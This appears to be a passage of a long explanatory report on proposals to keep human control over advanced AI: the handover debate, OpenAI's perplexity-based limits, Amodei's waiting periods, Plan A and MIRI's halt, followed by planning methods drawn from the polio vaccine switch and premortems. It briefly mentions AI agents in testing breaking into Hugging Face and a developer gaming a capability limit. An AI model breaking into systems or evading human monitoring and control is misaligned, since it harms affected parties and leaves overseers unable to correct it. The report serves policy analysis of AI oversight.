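The people who would take over if AI research went wrong may lose the ability to do so. In a September 2026 paper on automated AI research, researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark warned that as people withdraw from the work, they may lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to solve them (described in InfoCom, *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη*, 2026). The independent researchers who examined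 the Hugging Face break-in already needed AI to analyse what the agents had done. Leaving the aftermath to AI systems can therefore make later decision-makers less able to handle it themselves.

### The handover dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should let AI systems take over important decisions. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, Altman wrote early in the month that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that the need to keep control should ultimately limit AI progress. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also rejected a "handover" of society to AI.

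On 25 November, Axios reported that executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. According to a summary of the report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, unnamed sources said some employees associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reached a consensus that people would and should safely hand over authority to AI instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had consistently supported human control and that the company trained Claude to preserve it.

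Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reprints. He called the claim absurd and said that handing government to AI was "a terrible idea". He wrote that people have long defended autocracy on the grounds that it makes better or faster decisions, and that the case against autocracy applies equally to rule by AI. He distinguished government from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, on which his views were mixed. He did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. He also wanted caution in using AI for alignment research, because developers might not be able to trust the AI's work.

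He added that his rivals sell products that automate the same kinds of task, and that some of them repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different. He has a point about the products, but he had a commercial interest in making it, and his rivals had an interest in making Anthropic look extreme.

The public record mostly supports Amodei's account of his own views. Zvi, who often criticises AI companies, found Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence he found was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which was not Amodei's own statement. This does not settle what other employees believe. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that handover was a "silent consensus" and an extraordinarily common view among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them thought it was good. Zvi reports that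 Leike rejected that description.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but an AI system given only tasks can end up governing. If a system drafted 200 orders a day for a minister to sign during an emergency, she would have less than two and a half minutes for each, even if she worked on nothing else for eight hours. She would keep the legal authority, but the system would make most of the decisions. Altman also recognised this danger when he said, according to Business Today, that companies must guard against accidental as well as intentional transfers of control.

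Competition also pushes companies to hand decisions to AI systems, because a company that insists on human approval for every step may lose to one that does not. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" argued that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that for decades the organisations that embraced machines had been the ones that succeeded.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how far this has gone. InfoCom cites Anthropic's statement that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development, but Anthropic chose what to measure and publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure. Apollo Research (2026) said in May that its policy work would focus on this kind of automation. In November, according to Zvi, it warned of the risks of a handover and called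 for companies to tell the government how much of their research process they had automated. Such reports could alert officials to a handover while people still had the skills to reverse it, though they would not prevent one.

### Does anyone have an alternative?

Zvi's main complaint is that companies reject a handover without saying what they would do instead. He writes in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He thinks every known way of living with superintelligent AI ends in a handover or in something worse or unstable. The only exception he accepts is not building it.

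The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *Six thoughts on AI safety* (2025) that an AI scientist alone could not make AI safe. In November, by Zvi's account, he proposed instead that people keep control by using AI to monitor other AI, with aligned systems staying far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. Barak thinks the industry will fail at this on its current path. Zvi objects that the proposal needs a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

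OpenAI's essay of 30 November proposed limits on superintelligence that go further. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over the future.

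The essay accepts that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. This undermines the argument for leaving everything except alignment until later. People could have an aligned system that solved their problems, but no longer be able to tell whether its solutions were what they wanted, or to overrule it if they were not.

Alternatives exist, but only as outlines. OpenAI proposes a yardstick, but there is no agreed limit and nobody to enforce one. It also wants shared standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. Zvi would prefer not to build superintelligence at all, but this has the same gap, because it also works only if every capable developer stops.

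## Should developers wait at a threshold until the aftermath is planned?

In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for holding back AI development until safety work catches up. Both companies want limits that would bind their rivals too, but they differ on what should trigger a wait and what should end it.

The debate began on 12 September with Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that developers were improving their models faster than they could make them safe, and proposed three steps, which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes. Companies would admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would try to extend this coordination to authoritarian countries.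 Altman agreed and promised to let such evaluators into OpenAI. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the call to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the earliest of the November proposals on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on a limit to how capable their models may become, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to today's monitoring method, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out. Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026)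 notes that Pachocki specified neither the first limit nor a date for it.

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman published a proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human capabilities and to require proof of safeguards before each threshold. OpenAI would let the limits rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, and it wants the same standards to apply to every developer.

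Both proposals would measure capability partly by perplexity. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Perplexity depends on the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the model gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. A score of 2 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

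Developers usually report the logarithm of this number. On a sample of OpenAI's code kept out of training, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model scored about 0.76, and at that level OpenAI began getting solutions to previously unsolved mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. This modest improvement in prediction came with a very large change in what the models could do. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. That range is a forecast, not his proposed limit, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

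Perplexity is an average over a whole text, so it cannot show whether a model has one particular dangerous capability. Suppose two models predict the same four tokens of a computer program. Model A gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, so its perplexity is 2. Model B gives the first three a probability of 0.9 and the last only 0.1. The product is 0.0729 and its fourth root is about 0.52, so Model B's perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.92, which is a better score than Model A's. But if the last token is the sign that stops the program from reading past the end of a list, Model B gets it right only one time in ten, compared with half the time for Model A, and a mistake there could create a security flaw.

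A limit on how well a model predicts text can also miss general improvements. Pachocki acknowledges that a model becomes more capable when it reasons step by step, although its perplexity stays the same. A developer at the limit could therefore train its model to reason better rather than predict better, and still claim to be within the limit. Companies also test on different texts, so one company's 0.76 is not comparable with another's. A common test would help if someone could keep it out of every company's training data.

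OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests for these reasons, and accepts that applying the standards will require human judgement. Altman also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate advanced models and look for weaknesses in those models' safety cases, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. This would make the limit harder to game, but the companies would still need someone to settle their disagreements.

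### Why a waiting period slows self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would apply only to developers of the most advanced models. A qualified agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set capability thresholds. If a model crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety, the authorities could block its training or release. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but did not propose values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

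He is more specific about recursive self-improvement. A developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. The agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) explains that the wait would give human researchers time to study the new model before it helps build the next one.

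Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build a new model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. Five generations would take 180 + 90 + 45 + 22.5 + 11.25 days, or about 349 days. If the developer had to wait 90 days before using each new model, the total would be about 799 days. The wait would make the 180-day generation 1.5 times as long and the 11-day generation nine times as long. A fixed wait therefore slows ordinary progress moderately, but has a much larger effect when progress is accelerating rapidly.

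| Waiting period | Time for five generations | Most times in a year that a new model can start work on a successor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 349 days | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 419 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 649 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 799 days | 4 |

The times in the table are upper limits, because human researchers and older models can keep working during the wait. If the new model would do the research *s* times as fast as the old one, then in *W* days of waiting the old model does what the new one would have done in *W*/*s* days. Unless the old model finishes the job first, the real delay is

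delay = W × (1 − 1/s).

If the new model is twice as fast, a 90-day wait delays its successor by 45 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 7. If the new model is ten times as fast, the delays are 81 days and about 13 days. The same wait causes a longer delay after a bigger jump in ability, which is also when people most need to study the model.

Training time already slows the process. The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient methods could shorten the runs. A legal waiting period would still apply if that happened.

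### What Anthropic is trying

Anthropic's own 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment, is much shorter than the one he wants Congress to require. The Indian Express reports that METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. If each had helped build the next, a 14-day wait would have taken up a good part of the time between them. A 90-day wait would have kept the July model from being used to build other models until October. Outsiders do not know how much each model contributed to its successor.

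The exemption for safety research is hard to enforce. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work. A method that makes models easier to correct may also make them more useful. An evaluator inside the company could check how it classifies projects. But Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that companies have not given evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

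The delay to Anthropic's next training run has a clearer purpose, which is to make its model weights harder to steal and its next model better aligned. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. It is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

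Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot check how long the delay is. Tech Trenches also complains that Anthropic had already warned investors of a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October. But that disclosure is some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also means that Anthropic had decided on the delay well before Amodei presented it as an example for others.

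### How fast Anthropic is moving

The value of a delay depends on how fast the developer would otherwise have moved. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate this. It found that Anthropic's models had improved on the company's combined benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a statistical margin of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate was also about double, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

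METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers that share very uncertain. Progress had become 90% faster, so on that estimate AI alone would have made it about 70% faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important stages of training.

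The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later speed look more impressive. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold them, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

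In September, Anthropic said it saw no sustained doubling of progress. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate of 1.9 is consistent with both statements. It also drew on newer evidence, rising from an estimate of 1.7 in another Anthropic system card when METR added unreleased models, at least one of which finished training only that autumn. METR's margin of error includes 2, so its estimate cannot show whether Anthropic's speed-up was above or below a doubling.

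The finding may not apply to other companies. Exame reports that Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. But he thinks AI could help bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

Anthropic's six-week delay holds back about as much AI progress as an 11-week delay would have before October 2025, if progress is now 1.9 times as fast. The people working on safety still get only six weeks, and they can do 11 weeks' worth of work in that time only if AI speeds up their work to the same degree.

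### Rivals who do not wait

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese companies by more than six to 12 months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, quotes him on this and notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that waits alone can therefore quickly lose its lead, and with it the ability to decide how a new capability is first introduced to the world.

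A law would solve this problem among American companies but not with China. If each 90-day wait delayed American developers by 45 days and Chinese developers kept their present pace, four generations would use up a six-month lead. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and foreign data centres. China already suspects that American calls to slow down are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). Adding chip restrictions will probably strengthen that suspicion and make an agreement harder to reach.

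The Observer article argues for slowing the release of models but not their development, much as drug companies may study a dangerous compound in the laboratory but must test it before selling it. This would be less burdensome than pausing development and would help with misuse by customers. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and self-improvement also happens inside the company, so stricter rules on release would not address either problem.

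Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told his followers that Amodei would let officials switch off AI but hadn't explained who would check them. He also fears that the leading companies would write the rules to keep newcomers out. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly answers the second complaint, since a newcomer would face the rules only once its models reached the frontier. Officials could still abuse their power, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written rule could let a government slow every company except one it favoured.

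### Plans for a longer wait

The September paper by Chan and colleagues is about an *intelligence explosion*, in which automated research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Whether this can happen depends partly on *r*, which compares how fast the automated research workforce grows with how fast further improvements become harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating for as long as *r* stays above 1, and fades if *r* is below 1.

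Estimates from three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If it stayed in that range after full automation and no other obstacle arose, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. The data are limited, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent this acceleration. The estimate matters for the argument about waiting because if *r* is below 1, progress will slow down even without a waiting period, so waiting would have few drawbacks but also little benefit.

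Chan and colleagues want governments to use the time before an explosion to prepare for it. They worry that AI will speed up some threats, such as engineered viruses, more than it speeds up the slow work of making and distributing vaccines. They recommend funding medical defences, writing emergency plans, giving citizens and civil society AI tools to expose abuses of power, and learning to use AI safely in government. They say governments should have these measures ready and activate them as evidence appears.

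The paper also suggests limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period and ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. It does not settle what would end such a pause, but offers options to develop: a government could require adequate safety measures or consult more widely before letting work continue.

"Plan A", published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is far more detailed. It is a story, running to 2040, about what would happen if the United States made only good decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project who gives his own opinions, explains how it works:

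- *Control of chips:* America and China track down the chips used for AI and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The project thinks they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.
- *A rising limit:* from the early 2030s, both countries let AI become more capable at the same rate. Companies still build the models, and everyone in the world can use them.
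- *A long stop:* in the mid-2030s, progress pauses at about the level of the most brilliant people. Guarded data centres hold these systems while they work on alignment and many other problems.
- *The end of the stop:* once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, they give AI the final say over a few powers, such as launching nuclear weapons. Human governments continue to make ordinary policy.

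The post allows about ten years for the long stop, although the story reaches its end around 2040. The stop cannot last much longer than that, because agreements between rivals tend to break down. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. China might also have hidden 1.5% of its chips, and the project estimates that a secret programme using them would need somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. If inspectors missed 5% instead, the secret programme would have more than three times as many chips, and the safe period would presumably be shorter.

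Delay also does other harm that grows with time. If a medical treatment depended on a model four generations away, four 90-day waits could postpone it by up to a year, and some patients would die in that year. The Astral Codex Ten post adds that AI might help prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so at some point further caution about AI would leave people in more danger overall. The post estimates that this point is decades away. Plan A also leaves out much of the political difficulty because it assumes wise American leaders.

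The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants an international halt to work towards superintelligence. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers do not know how to give a model the goals they intend, and that a superintelligence with other goals would probably destroy humanity in pursuing them. Nobody would survive to learn from the mistake and try again. On this view, researchers need the halt to develop an understanding of AI that does not yet exist, so no one can set an end date.

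A 90-day wait is almost useless if MIRI is right, because no one could make a superintelligence safe in 90 days. But a halt could delay great benefits for decades if MIRI is wrong. A halt also needs inspections at least as thorough as Plan A's, and it would have to last longer than the period for which Plan A considers its own inspections reliable.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, which would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

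### What should end a wait

| Proposal | What the time is for | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first limit | Better ways to monitor models | Proof that people can monitor the model |
| Amodei's waiting period | Studying a model before it helps build the next | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Anthropic's training delay | Security and alignment | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress |
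| Chan and colleagues | Safety measures and slow defences | Left to policymakers |
| Plan A | Solving alignment with AI's help | Near-certainty that AI is aligned |
| MIRI's halt | Learning how to build superintelligence safely | Sufficient understanding, with no date |

A wait with a fixed end date is easy to check and cannot become permanent by accident, but work resumes even if researchers have learned nothing. A wait that ends only with proof of safety avoids this problem, but it may last forever if nobody can supply the proof, and a company that wants to restart has a reason to accept weak evidence. Amodei's proposal combines the two, since work resumes after 60 to 90 days unless the agency intervenes. This puts the burden on the agency, which would need enough staff and access to find a problem in that time.

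None of these proposals makes a restart depend on whether hospitals, software makers or other outsiders have finished their preparations. "Until the aftermath is planned" would be a bad condition, because nobody can plan all of it, so the wait would never end. A narrower condition could work if it named one preparation, a way to measure it, and a date on which someone independent reviews whether waiting longer is still useful.

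The developer whose model finds software flaws faster than people can repair them could have used such a condition. It released the model after three months, but software makers needed nine to repair the flaws already found, so their users were exposed for six. If no rival could have offered the same ability until the seventh month, waiting until then would have cut the exposure to two months. Waiting longer would have gained nothing, because attackers could have used the rival's model. To eliminate the remaining two months of exposure, the developer would have had to help the makers work faster, for instance by paying for more engineers or having its model draft the repairs.

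## How can planners find and test the assumptions in a plan?

Requiring one preparation before a release helps only if planners have chosen the right one. In 2016, health officials withdrew part of the oral polio vaccine worldwide and planned the aftermath in unusual detail. They set conditions for the withdrawal, built an emergency stockpile and had laboratories watch for the virus. More than 3,300 children still became paralysed over the next eight years, mainly because the plan relied on health workers stopping outbreaks quickly, and they often could not do so.

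### The polio vaccine withdrawal

Polio has three types. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which can pass from child to child where few people are immune. As it spreads, it can mutate until it causes paralysis again. Nobody had found wild type 2 polio since 1999, but type 2 virus from the vaccine was still causing outbreaks. It accounted for more than 97% of the 686 cases of paralysis that vaccine-derived outbreaks had caused since 2006, according to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine and Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent* (2015). So officials decided to remove type 2, and over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to a vaccine with only types 1 and 3.

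Planners knew that immunity to type 2 would then fall, because children born after the switch would no longer receive type 2 vaccine by mouth. They also expected a few outbreaks from vaccine virus already in circulation. Countries were supposed to run extra vaccination campaigns beforehand and to introduce an injected vaccine, which contains killed virus and cannot start an outbreak. The plan also included a stockpile of type 2 oral vaccine for emergencies. Planners expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after that, and judged that 519 million doses would be enough, down from 750 million in an earlier plan.

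*Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) found that the forecast of outbreaks left over from the old vaccine was about right. But the plan also assumed that health workers would stop each outbreak. The emergency vaccine contained live type 2 virus, so a campaign against one outbreak could start another if it missed too many children. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, laboratories identified 26 separate vaccine-derived strains after the switch, and 22 came from type 2 vaccine used inside the country.

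The first two years looked promising, with only four countries infected. There were 84 cases in seven countries in the third year, 544 in 21 countries in the fourth, and more than 1,000 in 24 countries in the fifth. Health workers used about 110 million emergency doses in each of the third and fourth years, even though cases rose more than sixfold between those years. The stockpile was running low. Manufacturers had stopped making the vaccine in bulk because of strict rules for containing type 2 virus, which also made it harder to bring the old vaccine back.

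One condition of the plan was that countries using the oral vaccine would introduce the injected one before the switch, but manufacturers could supply only about half the doses needed. Officials went ahead with the switch anyway and made 20 countries wait for the injected vaccine because they considered them lower-risk. Angola, which had no history of these outbreaks and was not a priority for the injected vaccine, later had 141 cases.

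Officials did monitor the virus. *Virologic Monitoring of Poliovirus Type 2 after Oral Poliovirus Vaccine Type 2* (Diop, Asghar and colleagues, 2017) describes how almost every country reported cases of sudden paralysis, many tested sewage, and laboratories tested the samples for type 2. Countries also searched for leftover vaccine, although most inspected fewer than 30% of their health facilities. But planners had not defined what would count as failure or scheduled a review to decide what to change.

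Roland Sutter, then in the World Health Organization's polio department, called the switch a success in an early article, *Study shows “the switch” was a success, but challenges remain*. The article described how quickly 155 countries had made the change. Sutter later co-wrote the 2024 evaluation, which judged the plan by what happened afterwards and concluded that "the switch was a failure". It counted more than 3,300 paralysed children in 43 countries and more than $1.8 billion spent on outbreak response. The evaluation did not begin until August 2023, and Molodecky and Sutter think a formal review in the second or third year could have led to corrections before the virus became established.

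The evaluation reports a tenfold increase in cases, but it compares eight years after the switch with a little over six years before it, when there were 318 cases. Annual cases rose about eightfold, from 50 to a little over 400. The switch also prevented some harm that these figures leave out. In rare cases, the vaccine paralyses a child who receives it, and type 2 caused up to 38% of those cases, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's page *OPV Cessation*. There were 200 to 400 such cases a year before the switch, so removing type 2 might have prevented 600 to 1,200 over eight years. That is well below the increase of about 2,900 outbreak cases, though nobody knows how many outbreaks would have occurred if the old vaccine had stayed in use.

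The polio programme commissioned the evaluation, and one of its partners, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, paid for it. Both had reasons to prefer milder findings, which makes the harsh criticism more credible.

### Assumption-based planning

The polio planners might have noticed how much depended on stopping outbreaks if they had written down everything that had to be true for the stockpile to be large enough. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out a method for doing this, developed at RAND for the US Army. The method is mainly for improving an existing plan. It has five steps, and planners can do the last three in any order.

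*Listing the assumptions.* An assumption is a statement about the future on which the plan depends. The plan states some assumptions, but planners have to infer others by asking what would have to be true for each proposed action to make sense. Interviewing the people who wrote the plan also helps. When RAND examined a proposed approach to land warfare, it found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One of these eight was that American long-range weapons would be effective.

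Planners can look for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is *load-bearing* if its failure would force a major change to the plan, and *vulnerable* if a plausible event during the plan's period would make it false. The Army's assumption that it would fight alongside allies was vulnerable but not load-bearing, because its operations would have changed little without them. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because its whole approach would have been at risk if they stopped working.

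People who look for vulnerable assumptions tend to extend current trends. To avoid this, RAND asked 16 of its analysts and Army officers to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before working out what the Army now did. Their questions showed which changes they thought were possible and important. For example, one question was whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman. A "no" would undermine the assumption that the Army would have a leading role in keeping global order.

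Planners can set *signposts*, which are observable signs, chosen in advance, that an assumption is failing. A signpost should be clear and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues take an example from Peter Schwartz, who had led scenario planning at the oil company Shell. In the 1980s Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for North Sea gas, which would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. An informal European agreement limited Soviet gas to 35% of the market, but political reform in Moscow might end the limit and lower prices. Shell's planners therefore identified Soviet politicians and economists who might lead such reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched for their rise.

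*Shaping actions* make an assumption more likely to hold, or occasionally more likely to fail, when its failure would be welcome. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* gives the example of having an unreliable car repaired before driving to a restaurant. In the polio programme, training vaccinators better and paying them on time would have made campaigns more likely to stop outbreaks.

A *hedging action* is a step taken now in case an assumption fails later. The driver might ask a neighbour beforehand whether he could borrow her car. The polio programme could have kept factories making the emergency vaccine, and the 2024 evaluation recommends buying it for more than five years after any future withdrawal. Hedging actions are harder to think of than shaping actions, because planners have to imagine in some detail a world where their assumption was wrong. Shell's hedges included cutting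 the cost of its gas platform and refusing to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

No organisation can take every precaution at once. Dewar and colleagues suggest choosing what to do now by asking how soon an assumption might fail, how much warning there would be and how long the precaution takes. If a signpost gives *W* months of warning and the precaution takes *T* months, planners can wait for the signpost when *T* is no greater than *W*. Otherwise, waiting would make the precaution *T* − *W* months late, so they should start now unless they can accept the delay. For example, a software maker that would have three months' warning before a rival catches up can wait to assemble an emergency repair team if that takes two months.

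There is little evidence on how well the method works. Dewar and colleagues accept that following one plan over time cannot prove the method's value unless somebody also follows a competing plan made without it. They rely instead on Army planners' reports that it was useful. Dewar also describes advising a manufacturer in late 2000 whose plans seemed to assume that the economy would keep booming. Its head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. These examples, chosen by the method's inventors, show that it can find hidden assumptions, but not that organisations using it do better than others.

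### Giving people permission to predict failure

Listing a plan's assumptions depends on people being willing to say that the plan might fail. A *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in a 2007 article, makes this easier. The leader explains the plan, then asks the group to imagine that it has failed spectacularly. Each person works alone to write down every reason for the failure, including any they would normally keep quiet about. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all have been heard, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan.

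In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planning air campaigns. A member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the program would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Klein supported the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein wrote that this made people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons. But *The premortem*, a summary of the research, points out that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones may not have been useful.

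In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. They divided the students among five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

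The study measured the students' confidence, not whether the plan would have worked. Losing confidence helps if people were overconfident, but it could also lead them to abandon a good plan. The later recovery in confidence is equally hard to interpret, because nobody tested whether the solutions justified it. Klein co-wrote the study, so it was not an independent test of his method.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff came closer to measuring usefulness. They randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams of four to six, which used either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Experts scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams identified significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes. The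 scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at finding the serious problems that its planners had missed. However, all the teams worked on the same case, and there were at most 25 of them.

Finding a risk does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through a year-long project to develop video games. On average, each team thought of about 18 reasons for failure and about 17 remedies. Teams often said that their game was too complicated, but surprisingly few then simplified their designs. The premortem clearly did not make them give up features they wanted, though there was no comparison group, and they might have changed even less without it.

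### Testing assumptions before spending the money

*Discovery-driven planning* adds a schedule for checking assumptions. Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan introduced it in the Harvard Business Review in 1995 for new businesses, whose managers have little experience to base a forecast on. Managers begin with the profit the business must make, then work backwards to the sales, costs and activities this would require. They write down the assumptions behind each number and choose a milestone for testing each assumption. They commit more money only after updating the plan with what they learned.

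The same approach works for a developer that wants software makers to repair 12,000 known flaws in six months. The makers need to repair 2,000 a month, so if each engineer can repair five a month, they need 400 engineers. The developer could check that repair rate after one month. If the engineers had repaired only three each, they would have fixed 1,200 flaws and left 10,800. Finishing on time would then take 2,160 repairs a month, which at that rate requires 720 engineers. The developer would still have five months to find more engineers or postpone the release, whereas a review at the end of the six months would come too late to do either.

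McGrath and MacMillan based their argument on the experience of companies. Cases like these can show how a mistaken number went unnoticed, but without a controlled comparison, planners can't tell how often the method would have prevented a loss.

An early test also has to examine the assumption most likely to fail. Molodecky and Sutter suggest carrying out the next polio vaccine withdrawal one region at a time, starting with low-risk regions such as Europe and the Americas. That would test whether countries can collect the old vaccine, but reveal little about stopping outbreaks in the Congo or northern Nigeria. Their other main condition addresses this weakness by requiring the programme, before any withdrawal, to eliminate the current outbreaks and show that it can end new ones within about six months.

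### Practising the day after

RAND's "Day After" exercises show what people would do if an assumption failed. RAND researchers began using them in the early 1990s for nuclear crises and later applied them to attacks on computer networks. Participants play senior officials in a crisis set some years in the future and have limited time to agree on advice for their leader. The story then moves forward to the aftermath, often of an attack, and they have to decide again. Finally, they return to the present and discuss what the government should do now to prevent the crisis or prepare for it.

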